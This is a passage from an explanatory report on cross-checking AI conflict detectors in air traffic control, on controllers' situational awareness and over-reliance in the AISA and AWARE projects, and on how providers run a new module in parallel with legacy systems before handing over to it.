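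Controllers' habits also affect the thresholds. In AWARE's interviews, all the controllers said they keep a buffer beyond the formal minimum, and they considered 2 to 5 miles appropriate in en-route sectors with minima of 5 to 10 miles. A program that withheld a warning because the calculated distance was 7 miles would hide a pair of aircraft that many controllers would want to act on. With a minimum of 5 miles and a buffer of 5, the program should keep every pair that may pass within 10 miles. In a neighbouring sector with a minimum of 10 miles and the same buffer, it should keep every pair that may pass within 15. The graph can store the minimum for each sector, so the rule does not need a fixed number.

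### Delay

The aircraft keep moving while the cross-check runs. In the worked example, the pair closes a quarter of a mile every second and loses separation after 148 seconds, when the distance falls to 5 miles. If the check takes 24 seconds, as AISA's slowest snapshot did, the controller has 124 seconds left to decide, speak to a pilot and wait for the aircraft to turn.

Delay can also produce false disagreements. Suppose the detector uses positions from 12:05:00, an aircraft begins to turn at 12:05:05, and the program checks the prediction against positions from 12:05:15. The prediction and the calculation differ because they use positions from different times. The program should first compare the prediction with the facts that were current when the detector made it, then check separately whether anything important has changed since.

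AWARE's developers use a related method for proposed manoeuvres. They test whether each proposal would be conflict-free if the pilot carried it out immediately, after 15 seconds or after 30 seconds, and accept it as conflict-free only if it passes all three tests. After 30 seconds the proposal expires and the program recalculates. A cross-check result could have a similar expiry time, so that a "passed" mark does not stay on the display after the traffic has changed.

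The quickest tests should run first. Physical limits and straight-line geometry need only the latest positions, so a small separate program can apply them before the graph has finished processing. The slower tests against routes and clearances can follow. If a conflict is more than five minutes away, the system can wait 10 seconds for a complete check before showing the warning. If it is two minutes away, the system should show the warning immediately, marked "unchecked", and add the result later. This would let some false alarms through.

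AISA did not test any of this under operational conditions. Tukarić and colleagues state that the system did not run in real time and that its parts were not fully integrated. The successful plausibility checks were therefore run on recorded traffic, where a late answer had no consequences.

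## What controllers did with the system's output

A warning that has passed its cross-check can help keep aircraft apart only if a controller notices it, understands it and instructs a pilot. AISA's researchers studied this stage in two simulation experiments with licensed controllers at Skyguide in Zurich. In the first, the controllers worked without the system, and the researchers later compared what the controllers had noticed with what the system found in the same traffic. In the second, the controllers received messages from the system while they worked.

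### Situational awareness and how to measure it

Situational awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them and what will happen next. Samardžić and colleagues use the account that the researcher Mica Endsley gave in 1995, which has three levels:

- Perceiving: the controller notices two aircraft at the same altitude.
- Understanding: the controller realises that their routes cross.
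- Projecting: the controller anticipates when and where they will lose separation.

Each level depends on the one before. A conflict warning supplies only the projection. A controller who reads "AAA101 and BBB202, 4 miles, in 8 minutes" still has to find both aircraft on the display and see why their paths meet before deciding which one to turn.

According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a team has good situational awareness only if every member has the awareness their own responsibilities require. A correct fact in the knowledge graph therefore doesn't give the team good situational awareness if the controller who needs it doesn't know it.

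Every way of measuring awareness has drawbacks. People can rate their own awareness, but they can't account for things they failed to notice. Researchers can stop the simulation, blank the screen and ask what was on it, but this interrupts the work. They can also ask questions while the traffic keeps moving, but answering adds to the workload. The AISA team combined all three methods and also recorded where the controllers looked.

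### The first experiment

The 20 controllers did 120 runs, including the practice runs and a quiet seven-minute scenario. They completed the four main scenarios in random order.

| Scenario | Aircraft | Minutes | Planned difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 24 | 15 | Several conflicts, one involving three aircraft, and a pilot who flies through the cleared level |
| High traffic | 27 | 15 | A pilot who does not adopt the assigned speed |
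| Military | 32 | 23 | Two restricted areas that open and close in turn |
| Short | 19 | 5 | A pilot who does not descend when first told to |

Two people played the pilots. The controllers knew the sector but not the simulator, so two experienced colleagues helped them use it. Each controller worked alone, doing both the executive and planning controllers' jobs. This setup left out the coordination with neighbouring sectors that takes up part of a normal shift.

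Häusler Hermann and colleagues found that controllers who kept their situational awareness fixed their gaze less on particular aircraft or conflicts and were better at filtering out information that was not critical. Staring at one conflict may be a result of having already lost track of the traffic, so the finding does not prove that looking around more would improve awareness.

### Controllers and system compared

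Samardžić and colleagues counted the failures of both the system and the controllers in 20 exercises. The system's only failures were ten missed conflicts. The controllers failed in all five categories, though rarely in three of them.

| What had to be recognised | Occurrences | Controllers' failures | What counted as a failure by the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from a clearance or route | 458 | 18 | No correction within 30 seconds |
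| Aircraft due for transfer | 307 | 4 | It left without a transfer or without clearance to its exit level |
| First call from an aircraft | 533 | 4 | The controller did not mark the aircraft as accepted within 30 seconds |
| Restricted airspace | 120 | 1 | An aircraft entered an active area |
| Conflict | 78 | 16 | The short-term conflict alert went off, two minutes before the predicted loss of separation |

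The comparison favours the system, because the controllers had to act and the system only had to produce an output. A controller who saw a speed deviation but dealt with something more urgent first would have failed after 30 seconds. The table also counts omissions but not false alarms. A system that reported every pair of aircraft as a conflict would never miss one, and Häusler Hermann and colleagues confirm that both the controllers and the system reported conflicts that did not exist.

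The system's clearest advantage was in noticing unexpected deviations, such as an aircraft flying through its cleared level. Nothing in the simulator would have alerted the controllers to that. Skyguide's own equipment has more automatic alerts, and Samardžić and colleagues suggest that the controllers may have been relying on such alerts. If so, these controllers would overlook deviations less often at work than the 18 failures suggest. The failures would also be a small example of what happens when people lose an alert they are used to.

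The numbers are too small to show whether the controllers or the system detected conflicts better. If no conflict escaped both, the controllers missed 16 and the system missed 10, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in three. The researchers report a significant difference for one category, probably departures from clearances, with a p-value of 0.013. Their printed test statistic, 4.098, is exactly the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so they seem to have copied the threshold instead of the result.

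The number of conflicts that escaped both the controllers and the system matters more to a safety assessor than either total. According to the paper's abstract, the system can make up for every lapse by the controllers, which would mean that no conflict escaped both. The published counts cannot confirm this because they list the controllers' failures and the system's failures separately. If the failures were independent, about two conflicts (16 × 10 / 78) would have escaped both. If the same traffic patterns caused both to fail, the number could be as high as ten.

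### The second experiment

In the second experiment, the controllers heard pre-recorded spoken messages at moments the researchers had judged relevant. They detected some conflicts earlier and solved them faster than without the messages. The summary by Häusler Hermann and colleagues does not give the size of the improvement or the number of participants, so the result is best read as a sign that such messages can help.

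It also provides little evidence of how controllers would treat wrong messages. The system could not yet run in real time, so the team presumably prepared the recordings in advance from what it knew about the scenarios. Controllers who benefit from well-chosen messages may do worse with a live detector that is right 70% of the time.

The controllers disliked receiving the system's output as speech. Radišić told CORDIS that controllers expect only pilots to talk to them, and that some found the information came too early. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, some controllers had difficulty working with the heavy load of speech from pilots' calls and system messages combined. Häusler Hermann and colleagues concluded that spoken messages were unsuitable because they distracted the controllers and added to their workload.

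Announcing every occurrence aloud would quickly become unmanageable. The 20 exercises in the first experiment contained 1,496 occurrences in 328 minutes of traffic, so the controller would have heard a message every 13 seconds on average. Announcing only the conflicts would have meant one message about every four minutes.

The project's final summary on CORDIS reports that controllers judged their own situational awareness more critically when they knew what the machine was aware of. This could be healthy if it makes them look again, but it could also lead them to start deferring to the system and dismiss a conflict they see because the system hasn't reported it. The summary doesn't show which happened.

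### Trust after a disappointing prototype

Half of the participants were willing to trust future AI-based tools, about a third were neutral and a fifth were negative. This was better than the designers could have expected, given that participants' experience with the prototype had been partly unfavourable. But the question was about future tools, which could be better than the prototype, so the answers don't show whether participants would trust a particular warning now.

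The shares are also imprecise. If they come from 20 people, "half" means ten, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 27% to 73%. All the participants worked with a partner in the project, so controllers elsewhere may think differently.

Häusler Hermann and colleagues list the unfamiliar simulator, the early state of the system and the poor interface design as limits on their results. These limits bias the results in different directions. The unfamiliar equipment probably made controllers miss more than usual, which makes the system look better by comparison, while the poor interface probably hid some of the benefit of the messages. A better display might therefore produce larger gains in the second experiment, even though controllers in the first would have needed less help on familiar equipment.

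### When to show a failed cross-check

The final summary on CORDIS recommends warnings only for important matters that can't wait, with everything else available in a more passive form. The following display, which is an illustration and not AISA's design, shows how this could apply to failed cross-checks.

| What the program finds | Time to the closest point | What the controller gets |
|---|---|---|
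| The detector warns of a conflict, but the cleared levels suggest there is none | 8 minutes | A small mark beside the pair, with the reason on request |
| The same | 4 minutes | The full warning, with the reason beside it |
| The detector predicts no conflict, but the geometry shows one | 4 minutes | A visual alert with a short tone |
| The position of one aircraft is implausible | Any | A mark on that aircraft's label |
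| The detector outputs an impossible distance | Any | The straight-line result, while engineers receive the error report |
| The detector has stopped | Any | A notice to the controller and the supervisor |

The alert in the third row has to come well before the short-term conflict alert, or it adds nothing. The controller can do nothing about the fault in the fifth row, so a detailed message about it would only take up attention.

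The first row reflects a conflict of aims that better design can only partly resolve. The main potential benefit of a learned detector is early prediction. Häusler Hermann and colleagues acknowledge that looking far ahead helps optimise traffic but does not fit controllers' need to deal with the most urgent matters first. Sending early predictions to the planning controller, who normally thinks further ahead, might help, but AISA could not test this because its simulations did not include one.

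### Ignored alerts

A controller can fail to respond to an alert at any of Endsley's levels, by never looking at it, looking without taking it in, or taking it in but misjudging what it means. In *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, Li, Li and Lyu (2025) use Endsley's theory to classify controllers' failures to detect warnings and try to tell the types apart by eye movements. Each type needs a different design remedy. A brighter symbol helps a controller who never looked, but not one who saw the symbol and thought it meant the pair of aircraft was safe.

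That last mistake is a particular danger for cross-checks. Controllers can easily read a mark that means "the graph disagrees with this warning" as "ignore this warning". After a few dozen marked warnings have proved false, a controller may stop reading the reasons. In the earlier example with 10,000 pairs, a check with 90% coverage and 5% false rejections left about 95 correct alerts among roughly 600. Someone who ignored every alert would be right about five times out of six, so reducing false alerts would help more than urging controllers to stay vigilant, which is unlikely to work for long.

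### Over-reliance

Overreliance on a tool is harder to observe than ignoring it, because nothing goes wrong until the tool fails. Short simulations are poorly suited to detecting overreliance. A controller who is new to a system and knows that researchers are watching has little reason to become complacent, and AISA's participants were also busy coping with an awkward interface.

The conflict counts suggest, as a rough estimate, that controllers and the system together might have missed two conflicts if the controllers had kept looking for themselves, and all ten that the system missed if they had stopped. The controllers missed more on their own, 16, but the short-term alert gave them a second chance in those cases, and it might not catch every conflict that the system missed.

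A tool may also be designed for controllers to rely on it more. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) finished its four-year LOKI project in 2026, and DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) presents the project's demonstrators for control rooms and cockpits. One is a digital controller that performs some tasks alone and coordinates the division of work with a human controller. In simulations, such pairs handled up to 25% more traffic than a sector's current maximum, according to Military Aerospace's *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*.

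This result is attractive to anyone short of controllers. But if a sector accepts the extra traffic and the digital controller then fails, the human controller is left with more aircraft than the rules now allow one person to handle. A rise from 20 aircraft to 25 increases the number of pairs of aircraft from 190 to 300. A provider could limit the risk by accepting only as much traffic as the human controller could safely handle alone for the first few minutes after a failure, though this would reduce the gain.

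Leaving the decision to a person is a useful safeguard only if that person has the time and information to disagree. Vendors often answer concerns about reliance by pointing out that a person decides. In September 2026 the American government presented SMART, an $875 million tool that recommends routes and schedules to the FAA's traffic managers, who manage traffic flow but do not separate aircraft. The head of the company that makes it told KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that the machine never makes a decision. The tool draws on more than 200 data sources. A manager can reject its advice for a known reason, such as a runway closure it has overlooked, but cannot repeat the calculation.

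### AWARE: estimating what the controller is doing

In AISA's 20 exercises, the controllers dealt properly with 1,453 of the 1,496 occurrences without help. A system that could detect which occurrences they had already noticed could have alerted them only to the few others. AISA's system couldn't do this because it monitored the traffic, not the controller. AWARE is intended to add this ability by estimating the controller's intent, attention and workload.

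The system compares eye-tracking data and a record of the controller's actions at the workstation with the tasks that, according to the knowledge graph, need attention. Suppose the graph lists a conflict between AAA101 and BBB202 and an aircraft due for transfer in 90 seconds. If the controller looks back and forth between AAA101 and BBB202, then opens the cleared-level menu for AAA101, the system infers that the controller is solving the conflict. It can then help with the conflict, for example by showing which levels are free, or handle the transfer.

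The second kind of help is meant to protect controllers' skills. *Achieving Human-Machine Collaboration with Artificial Situational Awareness (AWARE)*, a project page from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW), explains that the controller keeps working on real problems while the system takes over something unrelated. The aim is to limit the out-of-the-loop effect by not turning controllers into supervisors. Baumgartner's *How to participate actively in ATM Research in Europe* describes the same aim for the international controllers' federation, IFATCA. The federation had often been frustrated at being consulted only after researchers had settled a design, but in AWARE it is a partner and leads the group that writes the scenarios.

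A system that carries out a transfer by itself would be at EASA's AI level 2 and would have to meet stricter evidence requirements. It also creates a new kind of misunderstanding. If the system wrongly infers that the controller is about to transfer an aircraft, each may leave the job to the other. The display would always have to show who is doing which task.

### What the eyes can reveal

*Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, a paper about pilots, points out that people may look at an indication without understanding it, and may know about something they have not looked at. For instance, a controller can learn of a descent from the pilot's voice. The paper recommends supplementing eye-tracking data with other evidence, such as what people report or which controls they use. AWARE's record of workstation actions is evidence of this kind.

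Using the graph as the standard creates another difficulty. If a controller keeps looking at two aircraft and the graph contains no conflict between them, the system may classify the controller as distracted. But the conflict may be real and missing from the graph, in which case treating the controller's attention as a lapse would pull it away from a pair that needs it. Attention to a pair with no conflict in the graph should therefore prompt a second check of the pair as well as of the controller.

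Models of people also generalise less easily than their scores suggest. DIALOG, a parallel European project, recognises pilots' requests from speech and predicts how the controller will respond. It also trains models to estimate workload from speech, gaze and physiological signals. CORDIS's *Deciphering Intents of Air traffic controllers, workLOad assessment and Gaze analysis* reports promising results in "subject-dependent scenarios", which normally means that the model was trained and tested on data from the same people. Such tests don't measure how well the model works for controllers who were not in the training data, which is what a control centre wants to know. This resembles the leakage problem in the conflict detector's data.

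Lemetti, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Air Traffic Controller Workload from Eye-Tracking Data with Machine Learning*, studied 18 controllers under light, moderate and heavy task loads. Even a model that distinguished these levels perfectly would not show whether a controller had overlooked something, because a person can work hard and stay fully aware, or be bored and miss an aircraft.

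### AWARE's experiments and results so far

According to CORDIS, the work was mainly theoretical until May 2025, though the partners had connected the revised system to Polaris, an air traffic system from the Icelandic company Tern Systems. The University of Zagreb then hosted a month of data collection. Ukrainian controllers worked through three scenarios with realistic Swedish traffic and also played the pilots. Eye-trackers and physiological sensors recorded them, and they labelled their own data so that the researchers could check the estimates against what the controllers had been doing. The university reported two participants in the first week and planned for six in each later week, for a total of about 20 if nobody came twice.

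The labels are the most valuable part of these data, because a recording of eye movements does not include the reason for them. The labels are still imperfect, since a controller who labels a glance afterwards knows how the traffic developed and may remember a clearer intention than they had at the time.

Using a real air traffic system addresses one criticism of AISA, but the participants had to learn the system first, and the traffic was Swedish. People search an unfamiliar display differently from one they have used for years. A model trained on these recordings could misclassify an experienced local controller's quick, sparse glances as inattention, so developers would need to test it on controllers working their own sectors.

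The partners presented the project's main results at an open day in Iceland in June 2026. The results included the attention-tracking tools, the decision support and simulations with controllers to validate the system, but the University of Zagreb's account gives no figures. The project reports listed on CORDIS include one on the method for assessing intent and one on attention tracking, but none on the validation.

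The fall in workload is therefore still a forecast. Two figures would be most useful. The first is how often the inferred task matched the controller's own label, for controllers whose data the developers had not used in training. The second is how many deviations and conflicts controllers overlooked with and without the assistant. The partners could compare the second figure directly with AISA's 43 failures only if they used the same counting method.

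## Running the new module beside the legacy system

A control centre can't tell from offline and simulator tests how a conflict detector will behave on the centre's own live traffic. It can gather evidence by running the detector alongside the legacy system, which remains authoritative. The air navigation service provider compares the two systems' outputs and decides, step by step, how far to rely on the new module.

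### AISA's risk assessment

AISA's partners and advisory board held a risk assessment workshop on 8 March 2022. CORDIS reports that the project assessed the risks of its system and proposed measures to ensure safety. According to Häusler Hermann and colleagues, the details are in a separate report, D5.1, which is not in CORDIS's list of AISA's public deliverables. The public summaries do not specify the hazards or the measures, or mention a transition phase. The closest they come is the SESAR Joint Undertaking's statement that the project investigated how to adapt the automated system to changes while ensuring business continuity and safety. Those changes could be anything from a new sector boundary to the replacement of a centre's equipment.

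Skyguide hoped to learn from the simulator experiments how AISA reacts to new situations and whether it is robust enough, according to *Skyguide evaluating Artificial Intelligence to automate ATCO monitoring tasks*, an article from CANSO, the trade association of air navigation service providers. The experiments covered four scenarios in one sector, so they could only begin to answer those questions.

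Another European project, SafeTeam, has published more about the hazards of such tools. Its consortium lists hidden failure paths, different outputs for inputs that appear identical, and a shift in the human role from active control to passive oversight. Tukarić and colleagues say that AISA's code always gives the same output for identical inputs. But two live situations are never quite identical, and AISA's detector changed its classification during the approach for one pair in five.

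SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) gives the UK Civil Aviation Authority's view of an assistant for en-route control that runs in a shadow environment, apart from operations. The authority found that the assistant had no mechanism for detecting when its forecasts were getting worse, gave no confidence intervals, and made no allowance for differences in procedures between the London and Scottish regions. Parallel running can produce the data to close these gaps. The authority also found it unclear who would be liable if the assistant's advice contributed to an incident. Parallel running can't settle that question, so the parties need to agree on liability before a controller sees any advice.

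### The safety assessment of a change

Under Regulation (EU) 2017/373, a provider must notify its authority of a change to its system, and its safety assessment must cover the transition into service. If the authority decides to review the change, the provider must wait for its approval. The basic criterion is that the service should be at least as safe after the change as before. A provider that expects a temporary loss of safety must argue that later improvements will offset it. The provider must also state in advance what it will monitor to show that the criteria still hold.

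This criterion suits parallel running, which compares the old and new systems on the same traffic. Masson and Morier, who presented EASA's work on safety assessment, also suggest assessing several future scenarios, each with a likelihood, and including a remainder for every scenario that nobody considered. This is useful here because a module may take over in traffic that differs from the trial traffic.

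Under the UK authority's reading of the Regulation, the provider is responsible for validating and approving an assistant under its own safety management system. Authorities have no dedicated certification route for tools that only advise, and certification becomes a higher priority once a tool has a primary role in safety-critical work. A tool can acquire such a role without a formal decision if controllers come to depend on it.

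Under EUROCONTROL's assessment method, assessors first decide how safe the system needs to be, based on the severity of possible failures, as with aircraft (*Functional Hazard Assessment*, 2015, in the edition from Kosovo's aviation authority, CAAK). They then examine whether the proposed design can meet those safety objectives (CAAK's *Preliminary System Safety Assessment*, 2015).

Assessors of a parallel run should also look for hazards that neither system has alone. Test output might reach an operational display, or the module might overload a radar feed that the legacy system needs. A controller with two lists of conflicts may act on the wrong one. Trafikverket's *Säkerhetsbedömning Ny Teknik 2030*, a Swedish study, describes an attempt to bring "automation surprise" into established assessment methods. Automation surprise occurs when automation does something its user did not expect.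 This is especially likely during a transition, when controllers are used to the old system and barely know how the module behaves.

### From replay to handover

A parallel run can go through five stages. The criteria in this table are examples, which a provider would replace with figures from its own safety assessment.

| Stage | Who has authority | What the provider logs | What ends the stage |
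|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded traffic | Controllers and the legacy system; the module has no link to the control room | Inputs, predictions, cross-check results and software version | The module meets its targets on days that the developers have not used |
| Silent operation on live traffic | Controllers and the legacy system; controllers do not see the module's output | The same, plus the legacy outputs, all clearances, delays and outages | Reviewers have judged a planned number of disagreements and can explain every missed conflict |
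| Advice | Controllers, who see both systems | The same, plus what was on the display and how the controller responded | Controllers handle both right and wrong advice properly, at an acceptable workload |
| Limited authority | The module, for one task in stated sectors and hours; controllers can override it | The same, plus every override and every return to the legacy system | A planned amount of traffic passes within the safety limits |
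| Handover | The module, with the legacy system in reserve | The same, plus rehearsals of the way back | The provider retires the legacy system or returns to it |

Developers can replay recorded traffic as often as they like, running a year of it in a few days and picking out the worst thunderstorms. AISA reached this stage with simulator recordings. It stored every traffic graph together with its outputs, so it already had most of the log needed for a comparison. But a slow answer does no harm in a replay, and recordings usually arrive complete and in order, while live messages may arrive late, twice or not at all.

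Silent operation exposes these timing faults, but an engineer may see the module warn of a conflict that nobody in the control room has noticed. The provider should decide beforehand how to handle such a warning. The safest rule is that the engineer calls the supervisor at once and the reviewers mark the case as disturbed. If nobody watches the output live, the comparison stays undisturbed, but a correct warning may go unused.

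Once controllers see the module's advice, it affects the traffic that the provider uses to judge the module. Showing the advice on randomly chosen shifts and hiding it on others would allow a fair comparison of workload and late interventions. According to KUNR, the FAA will first use SMART, its route-planning tool for traffic managers, in a pilot project at three major airports in the Washington area. Don Beyer, who represents a nearby district in Congress, objected to the use of his constituents as "guinea pigs". Limiting a trial to a few airports reduces the possible harm but concentrates it on the people who fly through them.

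For a conflict detector, limited authority could mean that its warnings replace the legacy system's for level flights in one sector at night. The legacy system can also remain as a check on the new module. Thales, a supplier of air traffic systems, has developed a neural network that proposes changes to flight paths. Aviation Week reports that an existing certified conflict detector would validate each proposal, and that Thales expected the network to be in operation in five to seven years. Like other cross-checks, the detector could reject good proposals.

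Handing over to the new module requires a way to switch back to the legacy system that works under pressure. In STAIRS, a demonstration of alerts on board aircraft, crews could switch the experimental aircraft to its certified configuration or inhibit the new function by hand, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking. A control centre has to keep the legacy system running on current data, because restarting it would take too long. If switching back took four minutes, two aircraft closing at 900 knots would get 60 nautical miles closer in that time.

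### Judging disagreements

Suppose the module predicts that two aircraft will pass 4 miles apart in eight minutes, and the legacy system predicts 9 miles. The legacy system is approved, but its prediction could still be wrong. If every disagreement were counted as an error by the module, the comparison could never show that the module was more accurate.

Waiting to see how close two aircraft come seldom shows which system was right, because a controller who notices them will turn one. They may then pass 12 miles apart, and nobody can observe how close they would have come without the turn.

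Judging only the pairs in which no controller intervened badly distorts the result. Suppose the module gives 100 warnings, of which 90 are right. Controllers intervene in 88 of those 90 cases and, to be safe, in 4 of the 10 false alarms. The eight remaining pairs contain two correct warnings and six false ones, so the module appears to be right 25% of the time instead of 90%.

The distortion can also favour the silent module over the legacy system. Controllers act on the legacy warnings, so those conflicts disappear from the record. They do not see the module's warnings, so a conflict that only the module predicted is more likely to last long enough for reviewers to confirm it.

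One remedy is to calculate how the flights would have continued from their positions just before the intervention. This requires another trajectory prediction, which will tend to agree with the legacy system's if it uses the same wind forecast and aircraft data. Reviewers should therefore use the winds that the aircraft later met and repeat the calculation with several plausible speeds and climb rates. If the answer changes between runs, they should record the case as undecided. They can also compare the predicted and actual positions up to the moment of the intervention, which the controller's instruction cannot have affected.

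Another remedy is to ask experienced controllers. Henderson, De Ath and Pepper (2026), in *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions*, did this for a program that picks out pairs of aircraft a controller needs to watch or separate. No measurement can determine which pairs deserve attention, so two controllers from the London centre reviewed 50 traffic samples. They could mark an aircraft that the program had missed as "highly relevant" or of "some relevancy". One vote of "highly relevant" or two of "some relevancy" changed the label. The updated program had an F1 score of 0.84 against the final labels, compared with 0.69 for the original.

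During development, the controllers saw the program's choices highlighted and corrected them. People who start from a suggested answer tend to stay close to it. If the final survey worked the same way, the labels may favour the updated program. Reviewers in a parallel run should judge the traffic for themselves before they see either system's prediction.

### A paired comparison

Suppose both systems predict whether a pair of aircraft will come too close in each of 10,000 encounters, and reviewers establish the right answer each time.

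| | Legacy system right | Legacy system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Module right | 9,900 | 50 |
| Module wrong | 30 | 20 |

The module is right in 99.5% of encounters and the legacy system in 99.3%. The 9,920 encounters in which they agree add equally to both scores, so the whole difference comes from the 80 disagreements. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from an even one. With b = 50 and c = 30,

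χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 20² / 80 = 5.0

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time, which is reasonable evidence that the module makes fewer errors. Adding another 90,000 encounters in which both systems were right would not change the test result.

The result depends heavily on how accurately the reviewers judge disagreements. If they misjudge one in ten at random, the expected split shrinks from 50–30 to 48–32, and χ² falls to 3.2, which is no longer significant. The provider also has to set the number of encounters beforehand. If it tests the growing data ten times and stops as soon as the result is significant, two equally good systems have about a 19% chance of appearing different. Encounters that share a flight or a storm are not independent either, so it is safer to analyze the data by whole days.

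The module can be right in more of the disagreements overall and still miss more real conflicts. Suppose that 76 of the 80 disagreements concern harmless pairs, and that the module is right on 49 of these and the legacy system on 27. The other four concern real conflicts, and the legacy system found three of them and the module one. The module then leads 50 to 30 overall only because it gave fewer false alarms. Four cases are too few to show which system detects conflicts better, since a split at least as uneven as three to one would happen by chance more than half the time. Even if every disagreement about a real conflict favoured the same system, the test would need at least six of them to reach significance.

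To meet the Regulation's criterion, the provider has to state how many additional missed conflicts it would still count as "as safe as before", then show that the data exclude a larger increase. Finding no statistically significant difference between the two systems does not show that they are equally safe.

The 20 encounters in which both systems were wrong are the hardest to find, because a log of disagreements doesn't contain them. A random sample of 500 agreements would include one of them on average and would have a 36% chance of including none. Reviewers can search more efficiently by starting with the pairs that actually passed close to each other and those that received a late instruction.

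### Events that do not occur during the trial

Suppose an emergency descent crosses a sector once every two years on average. The probability of seeing at least one during a trial of T years is 1 − e^(−T/2), which is about 12% for 90 days and 22% for six months. Reaching 95% would take six years in one sector or about seven months across ten similar sectors, though the trial might still record only one descent. The 3/n bound on failure rates follows from the same arithmetic.

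Some faults depend on much rarer coincidences. NATS, the company that runs en-route control in the United Kingdom, suffered a failure of its flight data system on 8 September 2026. *NATS report reveals one-millisecond software defect behind September air traffic chaos* (Harding, 2026) attributes the failure to a tiny timing fault. A hypothetical fault of this kind might appear only if two messages arrive within a millisecond of each other. If each message comes about once a minute at random times, the fault will appear about every three weeks. If each comes about once an hour, it will appear about once in 200 years.

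CORDIS's *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows* describes a related difficulty in SafeOPS, a European project that predicted go-arounds, in which pilots abandon a landing and climb away. The project's coordinator pointed out that go-arounds are so rare that the quality of the predictions is hard to measure.

A provider can add rare events to the trial by feeding the silent module simulated emergencies alongside the live traffic. This tests whether the module, the cross-check and the alerts respond as intended. But because engineers choose the emergencies, the results can't be used to estimate how often real ones occur or how the system would respond to ones nobody thought of.

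### Trials in British airspace

In 2019, NATS announced a trial of AI in the control tower at Heathrow, part of a £2.5 million investment in a laboratory inside the tower. The system was meant to help controllers when low cloud around the tower hides the runway. Euronews (2024) reports that it combines radar and video to track aircraft across the airfield. According to Airport Technology, the trial would cover more than 50,000 arriving aircraft to ensure the system was accurate, and NATS would then present the findings to the Civil Aviation Authority.

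This case suits parallel running because, in clear weather, controllers can see whether an arriving aircraft has left the runway. If the system made no errors in 50,000 independent arrivals, the 95% upper limit on its error rate would be about one in 17,000. That limit would apply only to the weather during the trial, so the reviewers would need to count low-cloud arrivals separately. More than five years later, Euronews still described the technology as a pilot project.

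NATS also planned "shadow mode live trials" for 2026 with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, its partners in Project Bluebird. In the design Aerospace America describes, an AI agent receives live traffic information but sends its instructions only to simulated aircraft in a digital twin, a computer model that mirrors the real airspace. The researchers then compare its performance with that of the controllers at the London centre.

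A detector and a legacy tool can both assess the same real pair of aircraft. An agent that gives instructions, however, changes its simulated traffic, so the agent and the controllers face different situations after their instructions first differ. The comparison then depends on how accurately the digital twin predicts paths that the real aircraft never flew. Restarting the twin from live traffic every few minutes would keep the situations similar but hide problems that build up slowly.

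NATS does not appear to have published results from the live trials yet. NATS (2026) reported in January that a platform using the twin's technology had also helped assess trainee controllers in autumn 2025.

Henderson and colleagues, who also worked on Project Bluebird, compared their forecasting program with a standard forecast of traffic volume. The program uses a live feed of flight data to forecast, up to 45 minutes ahead, how many pairs of aircraft will need attention in one London sector. Its forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the later counts, against 0.55 for the standard forecast. The result is encouraging, but the later counts appear to come from the researchers' own program for picking out relevant pairs, which gives their forecast an advantage. Comparing both forecasts with the workload that controllers reported would be a fairer test.

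Operation Blue Skies, which began in August 2026, will use AI advice in real operations over the North Atlantic. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The UK and Google are testing changes to flight paths* (2026), Google's forecasts will identify where aircraft would leave heat-trapping condensation trails, and controllers will tell some flights to change altitude by up to 2,000 feet. About 10,000 flights should pass through the area during the tests. The project's technical lead at Google expects moving 1% to 5% of them, or 100 to 500 flights, to be enough for a statistically significant result. The tests will take place mainly in the winters of 2026–27 and 2027–28, with 20 to 40 test days each winter, according to the Aerospace Technology Institute's *Operation Blue Skies Takes Off*.

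A few hundred flights may be enough because condensation trails are common in that airspace. The same number of flights would provide almost no evidence about whether the altitude changes increase the risk of a loss of separation. That risk depends on controllers checking each new altitude against the other traffic, as they do for any altitude change.

Ordinary changeovers in air traffic control also take long preparation. NATS (2026) reports that it signed a contract in November 2024 to take over the control tower and engineering at Birmingham Airport, ran a 12-month readiness programme and completed the transition at midnight on 31 January 2026. This transition changed the service provider and did not introduce a new module, so it offers no evidence about how to compare two systems.

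### What parallel running costs

Two systems need two sets of computers, licences and maintenance. Engineers must enter every new sector boundary or letter of agreement in both, and if they forget one, the log fills with disagreements unrelated to the module's quality. Reviewing disagreements also takes time from controllers, who are already in short supply. If two controllers each spent half an hour on every disagreement, the 80 in the example would take 80 hours of controllers' time.

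Displaying the module's advice also takes up controllers' attention. A controller who compares two predictions has less time for the traffic, and disagreements often arise in situations that are already difficult. Showing the advice only to the planning controller would avoid distracting the executive controller, but it would not test how the executive controller uses the advice.

The advice can also give people false reassurance. SafeOPS's *Integrated Risk Framework* considers a predictor whose warnings are right 90% of the time but which misses about 80% of go-arounds. For every 100 go-arounds, it would give about 20 correct warnings and about two false ones. A controller who normally keeps a plan ready for every go-around may begin to relax when there is no warning. SafeOPS regards such unwanted effects as highly unlikely and much smaller than the benefits. This may be right for controllers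 who have just learned how the predictor works, but it is less certain after a year in which nearly every landing without a warning has gone normally.

A trial without incidents can reassure managers in the same way. If no aircraft came too close to each other during six months of parallel running, the controllers and the legacy system were largely responsible for that, and the module may have contributed nothing.

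Once the provider retires the legacy system, it can no longer fall back on it. Until then, the legacy system can fail too. On the day of its September failure, NATS (2026) handled 6,094 of the roughly 8,000 flights it had expected, and kept traffic safe by restricting the number of flights. Henderson and colleagues' forecasting program takes its live data from NATS's NAS flight data processor, apparently the system that failed. If a module and a legacy tool shared such a source, they would lose their data together, however long they had run in parallel.

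Once the legacy system is retired, spare parts disappear and controllers forget the old procedures. Keeping the straight-line calculation and the short-term conflict alert in service costs little, but neither predicts far enough ahead to replace the module's early warnings. The provider therefore needs a lower traffic limit that it can impose as soon as the module fails, and controllers who regularly practise working without the module.

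## Retraining a model in service

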